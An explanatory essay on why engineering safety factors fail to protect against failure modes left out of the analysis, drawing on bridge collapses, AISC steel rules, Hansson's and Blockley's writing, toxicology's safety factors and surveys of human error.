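# Why safety factors did not prevent collapses from failure modes outside the analysis

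## Factors of safety and what an analysis leaves out

A factor of safety is the ratio of the load a part of a structure can carry to the load its designers expect. Engineers use these factors for bridges, buildings, ships and machines because real loads and materials never quite match the calculations. Missouri S&T's *Allowable Stresses and Loads*, a teaching page for engineering students, gives a usual range of 1 to 10; below 1, the structure will presumably fail. Yet structures with apparently adequate factors have collapsed. In several well-known cases, the cause was something the designers had left out of the calculation or included incorrectly, such as an effect of wind, a crack that grew for decades, a weight estimate that nobody had updated, or a detail changed during construction. Engineers disagree about whether a larger factor helps in such cases. The question now also matters in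 AI, where some developers keep a similar margin between what their models can do and the level of ability they consider dangerous.

### One hanger, several factors

Take a steel hanger, an upright bar from which a walkway hangs. The demand on a part is the force or stress that loads put on it. Here the designers expect the walkway and the people on it to pull on the bar with 10 tons. The capacity of a part is the largest demand it can carry before it fails in a given way. If this bar can carry 20 tons, then

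factor of safety = capacity / expected demand = 20 / 10 = 2.

Each factor of safety applies to one failure mode, which is a particular way in which a part or structure can fail. A bar under tension can yield, which means that it stretches permanently. It can fracture, often where a hole has removed some of the steel. Or its end connection can tear out, at the pin, bolts or weld that pass the load to the beam above. Suppose that the hanger carries 10 tons, and that its bar yields at 20 tons and fractures at 28, while its end connection tears out at 16. Its factors of safety are then 2.0 for yielding, 2.8 for fracture and 1.6 for the connection, and the walkway will fall at 16 tons regardless of the other two factors.

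Professional rules work mode by mode in the same way. AISC's *Specification for Structural Steel Buildings* (2016), the rulebook of the American Institute of Steel Construction, has a minimum factor of 1.67 for yielding and 2.00 for fracture, and again 2.00 for tearing at a pinned end. (AISC (2023) has since announced a newer edition that replaces it.) The designer divides each capacity by its own factor and must keep to the lowest result. For the imaginary hanger the sums come out like this:

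| Failure mode | Capacity | Factor at a demand of 10 tons | Minimum factor in AISC's 2016 rules | Largest load allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding of the bar | 20 tons | 2.0 | 1.67 | 12 tons |
| Fracture of the bar | 28 tons | 2.8 | 2.00 | 14 tons |
| Tearing at the end connection | 16 tons | 1.6 | 2.00 | 8 tons |

The hanger "with a factor of 2" does not pass, because it is allowed to carry only 8 tons and the walkway needs 10. A failure mode that nobody thought of has no row in such a table, so it has no safety factor.

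Hansson (2006) makes the same point in general terms in *Safe Design*, a philosopher's account of engineering practice. A safety factor is typically meant to guard against one particular mechanism, and designers may use one factor against permanent stretching and another against fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loading. Hansson also distinguishes safety factors, which are multipliers, from safety margins in the strict sense, which are added amounts, such as the minimum distance air traffic controllers keep between aircraft. In looser use, "margin" covers both. The hanger's factor of 2 against yielding and its margin of 10 tons describe the same spare capacity.

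### Where the numbers come from

A figure like 1.67 looks as if someone had picked it by feel. In part it rests on older practice, but the arithmetic behind it is explicit, and it matters for what the factor can be expected to cover. Duncan, Fenves and Iwankiw (2006), in *Determination of Allowable Strength Design Safety Factors in the 2005 AISC Specification*, derive the factors from a second design method that corrects loads and strengths separately. In that method the designer multiplies the dead load D (the weight of the structure itself) by 1.2 and the live load L (people, furniture, anything that comes and goes) by 1.6. On the other side, the designer multiplies the calculated strength by a resistance factor φ, which is usually less than 1. To merge the two corrections into a single number, the derivation assumes a live load three times the dead load:

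(1.2D + 1.6 × 3D) / (D + 3D) = 6D / 4D = 1.5.

The safety factor is then 1.5/φ. For a tension member, φ is 0.90 for yielding, which gives a safety factor of 1.67, and 0.75 for fracture, which gives 2.00. Duncan, Fenves and Iwankiw list dozens of combinations of part and failure mode, with factors from 1.50 for some kinds of yielding to 2.50 for concrete crushing under a column base.

Every term in this derivation corrects a load or strength already in the calculation, so the factor allows for heavier loads and weaker steel than expected. No term covers a failure mode that the designer left out. The spare steel might still help against such a failure, but nobody derived the 1.67 for that purpose.

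Designers often apply the factor of safety through an allowable stress. Stress is force divided by the area of material that carries it. Designers divide the stress at which the material yields or breaks by the factor of safety, then make every part thick enough to keep its stress below the result. Blockley (1980), in *The Nature of Structural Design and Safety*, gives an example from the British steel standard of the time. The steel yielded at 247 newtons per square millimetre and the committee permitted 165 in tension members, a factor of 1.50. A hanger carrying 10 metric tons would therefore need about 595 square millimetres of steel, a bar roughly 25 millimetres square. A part in compression needs a different starting figure, because a slender strut can buckle (bow out sideways and fold) at a stress well below yield. An allowable stress, like a factor of safety, therefore applies to a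 particular failure mode. American steel designers now usually use allowable strength, which is a force rather than a stress, though AISC (2005) notes that converting between the two takes only minor changes to the equations.

Materials also differ in how they fail. A ductile material stretches considerably before it breaks, and engineers measure this by pulling a sample apart and recording how much it lengthened. Most structural steel is ductile in ordinary conditions. An overloaded ductile part visibly sags or bends, and it can pass some of its load to neighbouring parts. A brittle material, such as glass or cast iron, breaks with almost no stretch and little warning. According to Engineers Edge's *Factor of Safety FOS Review*, the usual rule is to base the factor on yield strength for ductile materials and breaking strength for brittle ones.

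The same steel can be ductile when warm and brittle when cold, especially if a crack or sharp notch gives a fracture a place to start. It can then snap at an average stress below its yield stress, as it did in some of the welded Liberty ships of the Second World War. A smaller example is the drilling rig Sea Gem, which collapsed in the North Sea in 1965. Blockley reports that the steel in its tie bars met the original specification. But the bars had severe notches, tests found that the stress at one tight corner was seven times the general level, and the air was at about 3°C. A factor of 1.5 or 2 against yielding, calculated from the average stress in the bar, does not measure the margin against brittle fracture. *Holistic approach in engineering design* (Björnsson, 2015) cites a 1976 survey by Smith in which 19 of 143 bridge failures were brittle fractures. Smith attributed their frequency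 to the change from riveted to welded steel.

### Four ways to lie outside the analysis

Blockley distinguishes parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers in a calculation, from system uncertainty, which is doubt about the calculation's model of the structure. In an example of the first, a steel beam rests on two supports in a laboratory with a weight in the middle. The formula for how far it bends is good, so if the weight is uncertain, almost all the doubt about the result comes from the weight. In an example of the second, a beam is fixed at one end and bent through a great many cycles. Here the engineer can know the load and the beam very precisely and still be unable to predict how the beam will behave, because the theory of fatigue, at least in 1980, was not good enough to model it accurately.

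A safety factor suits the laboratory beam because the designer can overestimate the weight and make the beam stronger. It is harder to say what a safety factor does for the fatigue specimen. Blockley notes that designers who used permissible stresses made no separate allowance for the two kinds of uncertainty, and warns that the standard calculations leave out human error, fire and flood.

A failure mode is unmodeled if the designers never compared a correct demand with a correct capacity for it, whether or not anyone knew of the mode. This definition is deliberately broad and covers both ignorance and blunders. A failure mode can go unmodeled in at least four different ways.

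Sometimes an analysis left out a failure mode because the engineers did not know about it. When engineers designed the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River in 1927, they did not know that corrosion could drive cracks through that class of steel in ordinary rural air, and the bridge fell in 1967. Metallurgists had already seen such cracks, but only in a few metals under severe exposure.

Sometimes people in another field know about a phenomenon, but the designers do not use that knowledge. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which oscillated until it collapsed in 1940 in a wind of about 42 miles an hour, is a debatable example. Blockley treats the mechanism as not really understood at the time, but also points to earlier suspension bridges that had oscillated.

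A third possibility is that the profession knows the failure mode, but the designers never calculate it or calculate it from outdated figures. The Quebec Bridge collapsed in 1907 after its designers lengthened the span without updating their estimate of its weight.

The calculation may also be for a design that differs from what was built. Two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell in 1981, after a change to the hanger rods during construction had essentially doubled the load on a connection. NIST, the US standards agency, found that the connection was inadequate even before the change.

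The boundaries between these categories are not sharp, and the Hyatt connection falls on one. Blockley's own classification has eight types of failure and groups failures differently. It combines phenomena that nobody understands with those that only specialists elsewhere understand, reasonably, because the profession has absorbed neither. The finer division is worth keeping because the remedies differ. More research might uncover an unknown kind of cracking, but it won't help an engineer who forgot to update a weight and needs someone to check the calculations.

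Omissions also differ in how much they reduce the safety factor. The hanger has a factor of 2 against yielding. If an outdated figure leaves out one ton, the true demand is 11 tons, the true factor is about 1.8, and nobody notices the error. If a late change doubles the demand to 20 tons, the factor falls to exactly 1 and the bar is on the point of yielding, whereas a bar designed with a factor of 3 would still have some margin. If a crack is growing in the steel, the bar's capacity falls year by year. A thicker bar might then last longer, or it might not, depending on how the crack grows and whether the steel turns brittle in the cold.

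### The disputed question

Definitions of the safety factor differ on whether it is meant to protect against failures outside the analysis, and a designer can use a factor of 1.67 without choosing between them. AISC's glossary has a fairly closed list of what the factor accounts for: strengths and loads that differ from their nominal values, uncertainty in calculating the forces within the structure from the loads, and the manner and consequences of failure. Hansson, summarising what he calls standard accounts of structural mechanics, also starts with loads and materials that turn out worse than expected, but he adds possibly unknown failure mechanisms and human error.

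There are four competing views on what protects a structure from failures outside the analysis. The narrowest is that a safety margin protects only against the failures that somebody calculated, and any other help it gives is luck. Hansson and others hold that margins also cover part of the unknown, since one reason for having them is that the calculation itself may be wrong. A third view is that human error causes most collapses, so checking people's work is more valuable than adding steel. The fourth is that designers should assume that some part will fail, for whatever reason, and arrange the structure so that the rest stays up.

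## The view that a margin covers only the failures that were calculated

The narrowest of the four views follows from a short piece of arithmetic. Like the walkway hanger, any structure fails in the mode with the lowest ratio of capacity to demand. So

true factor = the lowest ratio among all the failure modes

stated factor = the lowest ratio among the modes the designers analysed.

If the figures are correct, an incomplete list can make the stated factor too high but never too low.

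### Two modes, one of them missing

A hypothetical structure has to carry 10 tons and can fail in two ways. The designers analyse mode A, in which the structure can carry 20 tons, and they state a safety factor of 2. Nobody analyses mode B, in which it can carry only 9 tons, a factor of 0.9. The structure collapses when the load reaches 9 tons. If a cautious client insists on a factor of 4 and the designers raise the capacity in mode A to 40 tons, the structure costs more but still collapses at 9 tons, as it would with a factor of 10.

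Real loads and strengths vary, so it is worth repeating the exercise with probabilities. Let pA be the probability that the structure fails in mode A during its life, and pB the probability that it fails in mode B. If the two are independent, the probability that it fails at all is

P = 1 − (1 − pA)(1 − pB).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that pA is 1 in 100,000 and pB is 1 in 1,000.

| | pA | pB | P |
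|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 990 |
| Mode A ten times less likely | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 999 |
| Mode B ten times less likely | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 9,100 |

The tenfold cut in pA lowers the total risk by less than 1 percent, while the same cut in pB lowers it by 89 percent. Designers who knew only about mode A would report a risk of 1 in 100,000, roughly a hundredth of the real one. Whether the two modes are independent hardly matters here, because P must lie between pB, which is 0.00100, and the sum of pA and pB, which is 0.00101.

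Both calculations assume that strengthening the structure against mode A leaves its capacity in mode B unchanged. This is plausible when the modes involve different parts, since thickening a bar does not strengthen a weak pin, but it is often false when they involve the same steel. The second view starts from that objection. If doubling the steel in the invented structure doubled both capacities, its capacity in mode B would rise to 18 tons and the structure would stand.

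A part that engineers count as reserve strength can also add stress to a structure. The Dee Bridge, a British railway bridge of the 1840s, had cast-iron beams with wrought-iron ties attached. According to the forensic engineer Sean Brady in *The 30-year failure cycle*, engineers thought the ties provided reserve strength, but the ties put extra compression and bending into the beams.

### A probability that nobody can calculate

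The two-mode example is unrealistic in giving a figure for pB, because designers who have not thought of mode B have none. Wortman and Kee (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, formalize this point for nuclear plants. They represent engineering knowledge as a collection of events that includes every failure mode on the designers' list when the plant opens and grows with later discoveries.

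A catastrophe can occur only if a plant's protections are out of action at the moment they are needed. For a familiar kind of trouble, engineers can ask how likely this is, given what they know. But the trouble may be what first reveals a gap in the protections. In that case nothing in the current collection of events corresponds to it, and Wortman and Kee conclude that the probability is not well defined. A risk figure calculated from the known failure modes is then always too optimistic, by an unknown amount.

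The mathematical claim is slightly too strong. In standard probability theory, an event can have a probability given present knowledge even if that knowledge does not settle when the event will happen, and Wortman and Kee include the undiscovered failure among the possible events. The failure therefore has a probability in theory, but engineers have no way to calculate it. They could make a rough guess from how often past designs produced surprises, but this would not tell them which part to strengthen. In practice the difficulty is nearly as bad as Wortman and Kee describe, because designers who cut pA tenfold cannot tell whether they have removed most of the risk or less than 1 percent of it.

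Wortman and Kee recommend safety margin and defence in depth (several layers of protection) because unlisted failure modes escape the calculation. In their main example, a reactor in South Texas shut down unexpectedly in December 1995, and 3 of its 57 control rods stopped about three inches or less above the bottom of the core. Investigators found that irradiated fuel assemblies had become prone to buckling, which nobody had known to be a problem in that type of reactor. The rods still had enough spare capacity to keep the reactor shut down. The margin worked because it applied to the combined effect of all the rods, regardless of why three of them had stopped short.

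### Blockley, Scheer and Petroski

Blockley comes close to the narrow view in *The Nature of Structural Design and Safety*. He writes that suitable factors can prevent some accidents that result from design defects, but that accidents caused by people's mistakes will happen "no matter how high the values of the safety factors". Taken literally, this is too strong, since a factor of 2 easily covers a small mistake such as the hanger's missing ton.

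His broader claim is that safety factors cover only a small part of a structure's safety, and he has some evidence for it. He scored 23 failures against 24 possible contributing conditions, and variable strength, which safety factors do allow for, came 22nd. The scores were his own judgments, made with hindsight, and he warns that the failures were not a random sample. Elsewhere in the book he gives safety factors more credit, saying that together with cautious theories they cope with "all the unknown eventualities of the real world", although engineers may not realise the limits at the time.

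Scheer reached a similar conclusion in his book on failed bridges, which covers 536 cases. *Failed Bridges* (2010), the Happy Pontist's review of the book, quotes him as finding hardly any modern failure that more detailed calculation could have prevented. He found that the calculation had usually left out certain possibilities, or someone had been grossly rash. This supports the idea that including the right failure modes matters more than calculating each one precisely. It is weaker evidence about margins, because a bridge whose spare strength absorbed a problem left out of the analysis would not appear in a book of failed bridges. Blockley has the same difficulty, and he complains that there are hardly any published accounts of near misses.

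Henry Petroski, a professor of civil engineering and history at Duke University, has done the most to bring such case histories to general readers. In an essay for NASA (2013), he argues that a success may owe something to luck, and that true successes often work because their designers thought first about failure. By this reasoning, a standing bridge is poor proof that its designers identified the right failure modes. But Petroski does not treat the factor of safety as protection against only the modes they identified. Novel Investor's *To Engineer is Human*, a set of notes on one of his books, includes the old nickname "factor of ignorance" and the idea that extra strength lets several things go wrong without threatening the structure. Petroski's cases better support thinking hard about how a design could fail than the claim that margins cover only calculated failures.

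### Longer spans, the same stated factor

An incomplete list of failure modes can do more harm as a type of structure develops. Paul Sibly, a doctoral student at the University of London, and his supervisor A. C. Walker argued this in 1977 after studying types of bridge that engineers had built successfully for years before one collapsed. In the cases they singled out, they found that the engineers had provided the strength that accepted methods required. The bridges fell "because of the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour", in words that Brady quotes. Behaviour that hardly mattered in the early, smaller bridges had come to govern the large ones.

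Suppose, for example, that engineers give every new bridge of a certain type a safety factor of 2 against failure mode A. Nobody checks mode B, and the factor against it falls with the square of the span.

| Span | Stated factor (mode A) | Factor against mode B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 metres | 2.0 | 8.1 | stands |
| 45 metres | 2.0 | 3.6 | stands |
| 60 metres | 2.0 | 2.0 | stands |
| 75 metres | 2.0 | 1.3 | stands |
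| 90 metres | 2.0 | 0.9 | collapses |

After four successes, the engineers have more reason than ever to trust their method, but the next bridge falls. The 75-metre bridge has lost much of its real margin, yet it looks as sound as the 30-metre one.

The problem is much older than iron bridges. Petroski, writing for AISC (2006), recalls Galileo's stories of large ships and obelisks that broke apart after builders had carefully scaled them up from smaller ones that worked. If a builder doubles every dimension of an obelisk, its weight grows eightfold but the area carrying it grows only fourfold, so the stress from that weight doubles.

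The Dee Bridge is the clearest case. *The Nature of Structural Design and Safety* reports that Robert Stephenson's engineers sized its 98-foot beams with a formula from tests on almost perfectly straight beams of up to 10 feet. Casting technology was at its limit, and Stephenson had to accept beams as much as 3 inches out of line. A long beam that is slightly crooked can twist and bow sideways under load, which engineers call lateral-torsional buckling. Nobody expected this failure mode at the time, though it is now a standard check for beams.

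Engineers had built about 60 similar bridges since 1831, and the Dee bridge had the longest span. According to a historian whom Petroski quotes in American Scientist (2004), the government inspector disliked the design but passed it in 1846, and virtually admitted that he did so because so many apparently successful ones existed. The bridge collapsed the following year, just after the railway added gravel to its roadbed.

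In a lecture reported by Northwestern University (2012), Petroski described how John Roebling used weight, stiffness, stays and trusses to steady the Niagara suspension bridge of the 1850s. Later engineers gradually reduced these, partly to save money, until the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940. According to Brady, Roebling's precautions had worked so well that by the 1900s hardly any designers still thought about wind-driven motion. Sibly and Walker believed that designers elsewhere had also forgotten where a method came from and when it stopped being valid, until one of them "simply extended the design method once too often".

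### Evidence from a handful of bridges

Sibly and Walker also noticed that their major collapses came roughly 30 years apart: the Dee in 1847, the Tay Bridge in Scotland in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940, and two bridges made of hollow steel girders, at Milford Haven and Melbourne, in 1970. They suggested that 30 years might be long enough for a communication gap to open between generations of engineers, but offered the timing only as "a point for discussion". They were right to be cautious, because Brady reports that they had examined 143 accidents, and it is not hard to find a few at regular intervals among that many.

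In 1993 Petroski used the pattern to suggest that a major bridge failure might come around 2000, most likely in a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs on straight cables from one or more towers. The Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters*, an Alaskan science column, reported the prediction in advance. No such collapse came. Petroski then counted two footbridges, in Paris and London, that had swayed so much that the authorities closed them, although neither was cable-stayed and neither fell. After a highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover that 2007 might still be within range. According to Brady, Petroski has since excluded that collapse because its cause was undersized connecting plates, not a new type of behaviour. By the same pattern, the next failure is due around 2030. The cycle should carry almost no weight, because a forecast this flexible is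 very hard to prove wrong.

The argument about success does not depend on the cycle, but it has its own selection problem. A few famous collapses cannot show how often engineers stretched a design without causing one. The Forth Bridge in Scotland was huge and of a type that was still relatively unfamiliar, and it was an immediate success. Cable-stayed bridges grew much longer during the 1990s, and many had trouble with vibrating cables. Engineers fitted dampers, and by 2004 no completed cable-stayed bridge had failed catastrophically. Without a count of such cases, nobody can say how much a run of successes raises the chance of a collapse.

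The Tay Bridge does not fit the pattern very well either, because wind was a familiar load that its designer underestimated. American Scientist notes that none of the bridge's spans exceeded what engineers had already built. The president of the inquiry called it badly designed, badly constructed and badly maintained. The designer had assumed a maximum wind force barely one-fifth of what the bridge might have met on the night it fell. A factor of 2 doesn't cover a fivefold error in the load, so the collapse still shows the limits of a stated factor.

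The two footbridges are better evidence than the cycle Petroski fitted them into. People walking push a deck sideways as well as down, and the sideways push has half the frequency of their footsteps. Designers did not include this push in their loads, and it had rarely mattered. The Paris and London bridges happened to have natural sideways frequencies close to that of this push, so a small sway made people fall into step to keep their balance, which made the sway worse. The builders in Paris had tested their bridge with 150 people dancing to a beat chosen to expose this kind of weakness, but it still swayed on opening day in 1999. London's Millennium Bridge closed three days after it opened in 2000. A larger safety factor against breaking under the crowd's weight would not in itself have changed either bridge's natural frequency. Björnsson points out that researchers had recorded a similar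 sway on a bridge in Japan and published the results in an earthquake engineering journal in 1993, but the designers of the London bridge had not come across them.

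## The view that margins also cover part of the unknown

Hansson argues that engineers can hardly correct a calculation for the possibility that the calculation itself is wrong, and he sees safety factors as a way to allow for that possibility. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude that safety factors are indispensable against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

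### What the factors are supposed to make up for

In full, Hansson's list of what safety factors compensate for has five items:

1. loads higher than the designers foresaw
2. material worse than they foresaw
3. an imperfect theory of how the part fails
4. failure mechanisms that may be unknown
5. human error, for instance in the design.

The first two concern variation, which engineers can often describe with probabilities, while the other three concern gaps or mistakes in engineers' knowledge. *Generalizing the safety factor approach* (Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson, 2006) draws the same distinction. It adds that toxicologists, who divide doses by safety factors, have similar problems, though the two professions do not appear to have discussed them with each other.

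Hansson credits the list to two engineers, Franz Knoll and F. Moses. Knoll's *Commentary on the basic philosophy and recent development of safety margins* (1976) was mostly concerned with the fifth item. Knoll found that human error was the main source of structural failure, and proposed splitting the margin into partial factors, with the factor for human error as the basic margin. He was arguing for this reform while code writers were reducing margins, and he criticised Canada's 1975 building code for cutting them to unacceptably low levels.

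Hansson may therefore be a little generous in calling the list standard. The derivation of the American steel factors has no term for the last two items, and engineers still disagree about whether safety factors cover them. One textbook definition collected in a report for NASA (2001) includes "possible unknown variables in the analysis" among the things a factor allows for, but *Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors* (2021), a paper for an international association of bridge engineers, holds that safety factors by their nature do not cover human error. The list also records only what engineers intend, and a margin helps against a failure that nobody analysed only if the spare steel physically helps to resist that failure.

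### How steel for one mode can help in another

Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* gives an example from nature. Tree trunks are stronger than ordinary weather requires, and the surplus strength lets a tree survive a storm even after insects have damaged it.

The same thing can happen in the invented structure with two failure modes. It has a factor of 2 in mode A, which the designers analysed, and 0.9 in mode B, which they missed. Suppose that whenever the designers raise the factor on A by a fraction x, the factor on B rises by s times x, where s is the spillover share. The structure stands if

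0.9 × (1 + s × x) ≥ 1, which means that s × x must be at least 0.11.

If s is 1, raising the factor on A by 11 percent, from 2 to about 2.2, prevents the collapse. If s is 0.1, the designers have to more than double it. A larger shortfall in mode B makes the numbers much worse:

| Spillover share s | Approximate factor needed on A if B starts at 0.9 | Factor needed on A if B starts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
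| 1 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 2.9 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 22 |
| 0 | no factor is enough | no factor is enough |

The bottom row shows the narrow view. In these terms, much of the disagreement is about how often s is well above zero. For a given pair of modes, a mechanical analysis can often show whether it is.

A slender steel strut with a solid square cross-section yields at a load proportional to its area, but buckles at a load proportional to the square of its area. If the designers make the area 10 percent larger, the factor on yielding rises by 10 percent and the factor on buckling by 21 percent, so s is about 2. They could get the same 10 percent on yielding by using stronger steel at the same size, but s would then be 0, because buckling in a slender strut depends on stiffness, which is almost the same in all structural steels. If nobody checked buckling, the two struts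 would have the same calculated safety factor, though only the thicker one would be safer against buckling.

Extra thickness usually helps against fatigue too. Under a common design rule for welded steel, fatigue life is inversely proportional to the cube of the stress range. By that rule, a bar with 10 percent more cross-sectional area lasts about a third longer under the same traffic, which may give an inspector time to find a crack.

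A margin is most likely to cover an unanalyzed failure mode when that mode affects the same part under the same load as the analyzed one and the shortfall is modest. It also depends on the designers leaving some surplus in place. Moses (1997) notes in *Problems and prospects of reliability-based optimization* that most structural optimization studies had used the accepted safety factors from design codes. A designer who trims every part until it only just meets those factors saves steel, but some of that steel may have protected against a mode the code does not mention.

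### When extra strength does nothing, or does harm

Stronger steel in a slender strut is one case of zero spillover, and the swaying footbridges in Paris and London were close to another.

Adding margin against one failure mode can also weaken a structure against another. In a thick steel plate, the surrounding metal stops the steel near the tip of a crack from contracting sideways, so that steel stretches less before it breaks. Doubling the thickness halves the average stress, but if it also cuts the plate's resistance to cracking by more than half, the thicker plate breaks at a lower load than the thin one. Choosing a stronger steel can have a similar effect, because stronger steels often resist cracks less well.

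Weight is another way for extra steel to do harm. Suppose that the designers of the two-mode structure add steel that raises its capacity in mode A from 20 tons to 30, and that this steel weighs 2 tons. The structure now has to carry 12 tons. Its factor on A rises from 2 to 2.5, and everyone who reads the calculation sees an improvement of 25 percent. If the new steel does nothing for mode B, the factor there falls from 0.9 to 0.75. The spillover share is about −0.7, and a larger margin of the same kind would make the collapse more certain. (Weight is not always a burden, since a heavy bridge deck can be steadier in wind than a light one.)

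Clausen and colleagues call such side effects countervailing risks and count them among the problems that engineering shares with toxicology. People can also produce these risks by changing their behavior. Hansson cites evidence that drivers with better brakes drove faster or braked later, and so lost some of the safety that the brakes provided.

### Can anyone size a factor for an unknown?

One objection to Hansson is that designers cannot choose the right factor for a failure mode that nobody has identified. In the table, the factor needed on A ranges from 2.2 to 22, and in the last row no factor works. To know which row and column apply, the designers would need to know the spillover share and the shortfall in mode B, and if they knew those, they could fix mode B itself.

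Engineers have mostly chosen safety factors by experience, as the blog post *Factors of safety* (2025) describes. When a factor has worked for decades, the structures built with it have withstood every failure mode they met, including any that nobody listed. That record is evidence about the unknown that a calculation from the known modes cannot supply. But it applies only to structures like the old ones, and the Dee Bridge showed how badly it can mislead when spans get longer. The blog post adds that a run of success can also persuade people that past designs were too cautious and that they can reduce the factor.

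Toxicologists go further and lower the exposure limit to allow for studies that nobody has done. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) describes the method. Toxicologists start with the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals, say 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. They commonly divide by 10 because humans may be more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others, which leaves 0.5 milligrams. If the studies did not look for enough of the possible harms, toxicologists divide again by a "database factor" between 1 and 100. A database factor of 10 lowers the limit to 0.05 milligrams.

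The number is a convention, but there is a physical reason for the method to work. Clausen and Cantwell point out that it relies on the assumption that a smaller dose is never more likely to cause a given response than a larger one. If so, cutting the dose reduces, or at least does not increase, the risk of every dose-related harm, including harms nobody has studied. Engineers can do much the same by limiting the load. If the owners of the two-mode structure cut its load from 10 tons to 8, the factor on A rises to 2.5 and the factor on B to about 1.1. The structure then stands even if nobody knows about mode B. For any failure that this load causes, the spillover share is 1. A weight limit does not prevent a failure caused by wind or corrosion alone.

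Even in toxicology, a factor of 10 may be too small. Clausen and Cantwell note that learning more about a substance can call for a larger factor, because the new information may show that humans are far more sensitive to it than rats. Hansson concedes in *Safety Factors* that the exact effect of a factor on the risk is unknown, since nobody knows how the body responds at very low doses. So toxicology shows that people can choose a factor for the unknown by reasoning, but not that they can choose one that is large enough.

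### Why not use probabilities instead?

Some engineers would rather not use a safety factor. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that the probability of failure should replace it, because loads and strengths both vary and no single value of the factor has any engineering significance. That would work for the first two items on Hansson's list if the probabilities were accurate.

The probabilities of extreme values are often unknown, even for a familiar load. Hansson explains that the data may be too few to show which of two standard bell-like curves, the gamma and the lognormal, describes a quantity better. The choice hardly matters near the middle but matters a great deal at the extremes, where structures fail. For example, if a load averages 10 tons with a standard deviation of 3, both curves give a chance of about 15 percent that it will exceed 13 tons. But the chance that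 it will exceed 30 tons is about 1 in 20,000 on the lognormal curve and 1 in 400,000 on the gamma curve.

For an unknown failure mode, engineers have no curves to choose between. Doorn and Hansson therefore treat the methods as complementary. Probabilities help engineers set priorities and judge what a safety measure achieves, but in most applications they do not give an objective figure for the chance of failure. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, takes a probabilistic approach and believes that the theory should in principle handle every kind of uncertainty, but he acknowledges that in practice engineers still add other protections, such as designing for robustness.

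### Lifeboats for an unsinkable ship

Hansson treats the safety factor as one of four general safety principles, not as sufficient by itself. The others are inherently safe design, which removes a hazard instead of containing it; multiple independent barriers, which take over from one another when one fails; and automatic shutdown, as with a safety valve on a boiler. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, sort 24 such principles into four families, one of which is safety reserves.

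In Hansson's best argument for the combination, an imaginary shipbuilder has a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, and an analyst calculates that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong, and leaving them out would then be disastrous.

Some invented figures show how little doubt this requires. Suppose the analyst puts the chance of sinking at 1 in a million. Suppose also that there is 1 chance in 1,000 that the analysis has missed a serious flaw, and that a ship with such a flaw has 1 chance in 10 of sinking. That possibility adds 1 chance in 10,000 of sinking, a hundred times the analyst's figure, and the cost per life saved drops to about 10 million dollars. Hansson would probably object to putting numbers on an unknown flaw. But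 the case for the lifeboats does not depend on getting those numbers right or on guessing what the flaw is.

Sweden's plan for nuclear waste, another of his examples, follows the same reasoning. The waste goes into copper canisters surrounded by clay, deep in rock. By the usual standards of probabilistic analysis, this is more protection than the waste needs. Hansson argues that the extra layers are justified because the copper might fail for a reason outside the calculations. A thicker canister would help only against failures that thickness slows. The clay can hold back the waste however the copper fails, unless the same cause has also damaged the clay.

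## The view that human error, not chance or ignorance, brings structures down

In April 2003, five balconies fell from a new apartment building in Maastricht, in the Netherlands, and killed two people. A heavily loaded steel column that helped support them stood on a small concrete ridge at the edge of the lowest slab. *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases* (Terwel, Boot and Nelisse, 2014) links the collapse to two changes in the design. The designers had moved the column towards the edge for appearance, which is why there was a ridge. During construction, somebody made the lowest slab thinner to save money, and the foundation wall then no longer supported the ridge properly. People on site noticed cracks and fitted a steel support, but the ridge broke anyway. A court fined the engineer responsible 22,500 euros because nobody had adequately checked the detail of the ridge or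 investigated further when it cracked.

Existing theory was enough to show that the ridge was too weak. The third of the four views is that most collapses, like this one, come from gross errors, meaning human mistakes in design, construction or use that lie outside the random variation a design code allows for. If so, more steel and more research are both poor remedies, and the money should go into checking, competence and organisation. Knoll agreed about the cause but concluded instead that the safety factor for human error should be the basic one.

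The view has long had official support. The Bragg Report, on temporary supports at British building sites in the 1970s, found hardly any failures that the technology of the day could not have prevented (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023, *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*). But most of the evidence comes from surveys that count failures by cause, and their results depend a good deal on who collected the cases and what they called an error.

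### Eight hundred damage claims

The best-known survey is Swiss, Matousek and Schneider's *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken* (1976). It covers 800 cases of damage, which according to Terwel and colleagues came from insurance companies. Errors accounted for about 75 percent of the cases and 90 percent of the cost of the damage, and the remainder came from risks that people had knowingly accepted. Later writers often say that human error causes 80 or 90 percent of structural failures, but the 90 percent in the Swiss survey is a share of the cost.

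For 723 of the cases, Matousek and Schneider recorded how the people involved had dealt with the eventual cause of the damage. They had not considered it in 26 percent of these cases, had considered it incorrectly in another 26 percent, and had considered it insufficiently in 16 percent. They had considered it and accepted the risk in 22 percent, and how they had dealt with it was unknown in the remaining 10 percent. So in at least two-thirds of the cases, the analysis had missed or mishandled the cause of the damage. Among 295 cases with mistakes in planning and design, conceptual errors and errors in structural analysis made up 34 percent each, and faulty drawings and specifications made up 19 percent.

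Most of the 800 cases were not collapses. In about half, the damage cost less than 20,000 Swiss francs. Only 384 concerned load-bearing structures, and these included excessive cracks and sagging floors. About 110 of the 384 (29 percent) were collapses, and in about 50 more the structure lost its equilibrium. Collapses probably have a different mixture of causes from cracks and sagging floors.

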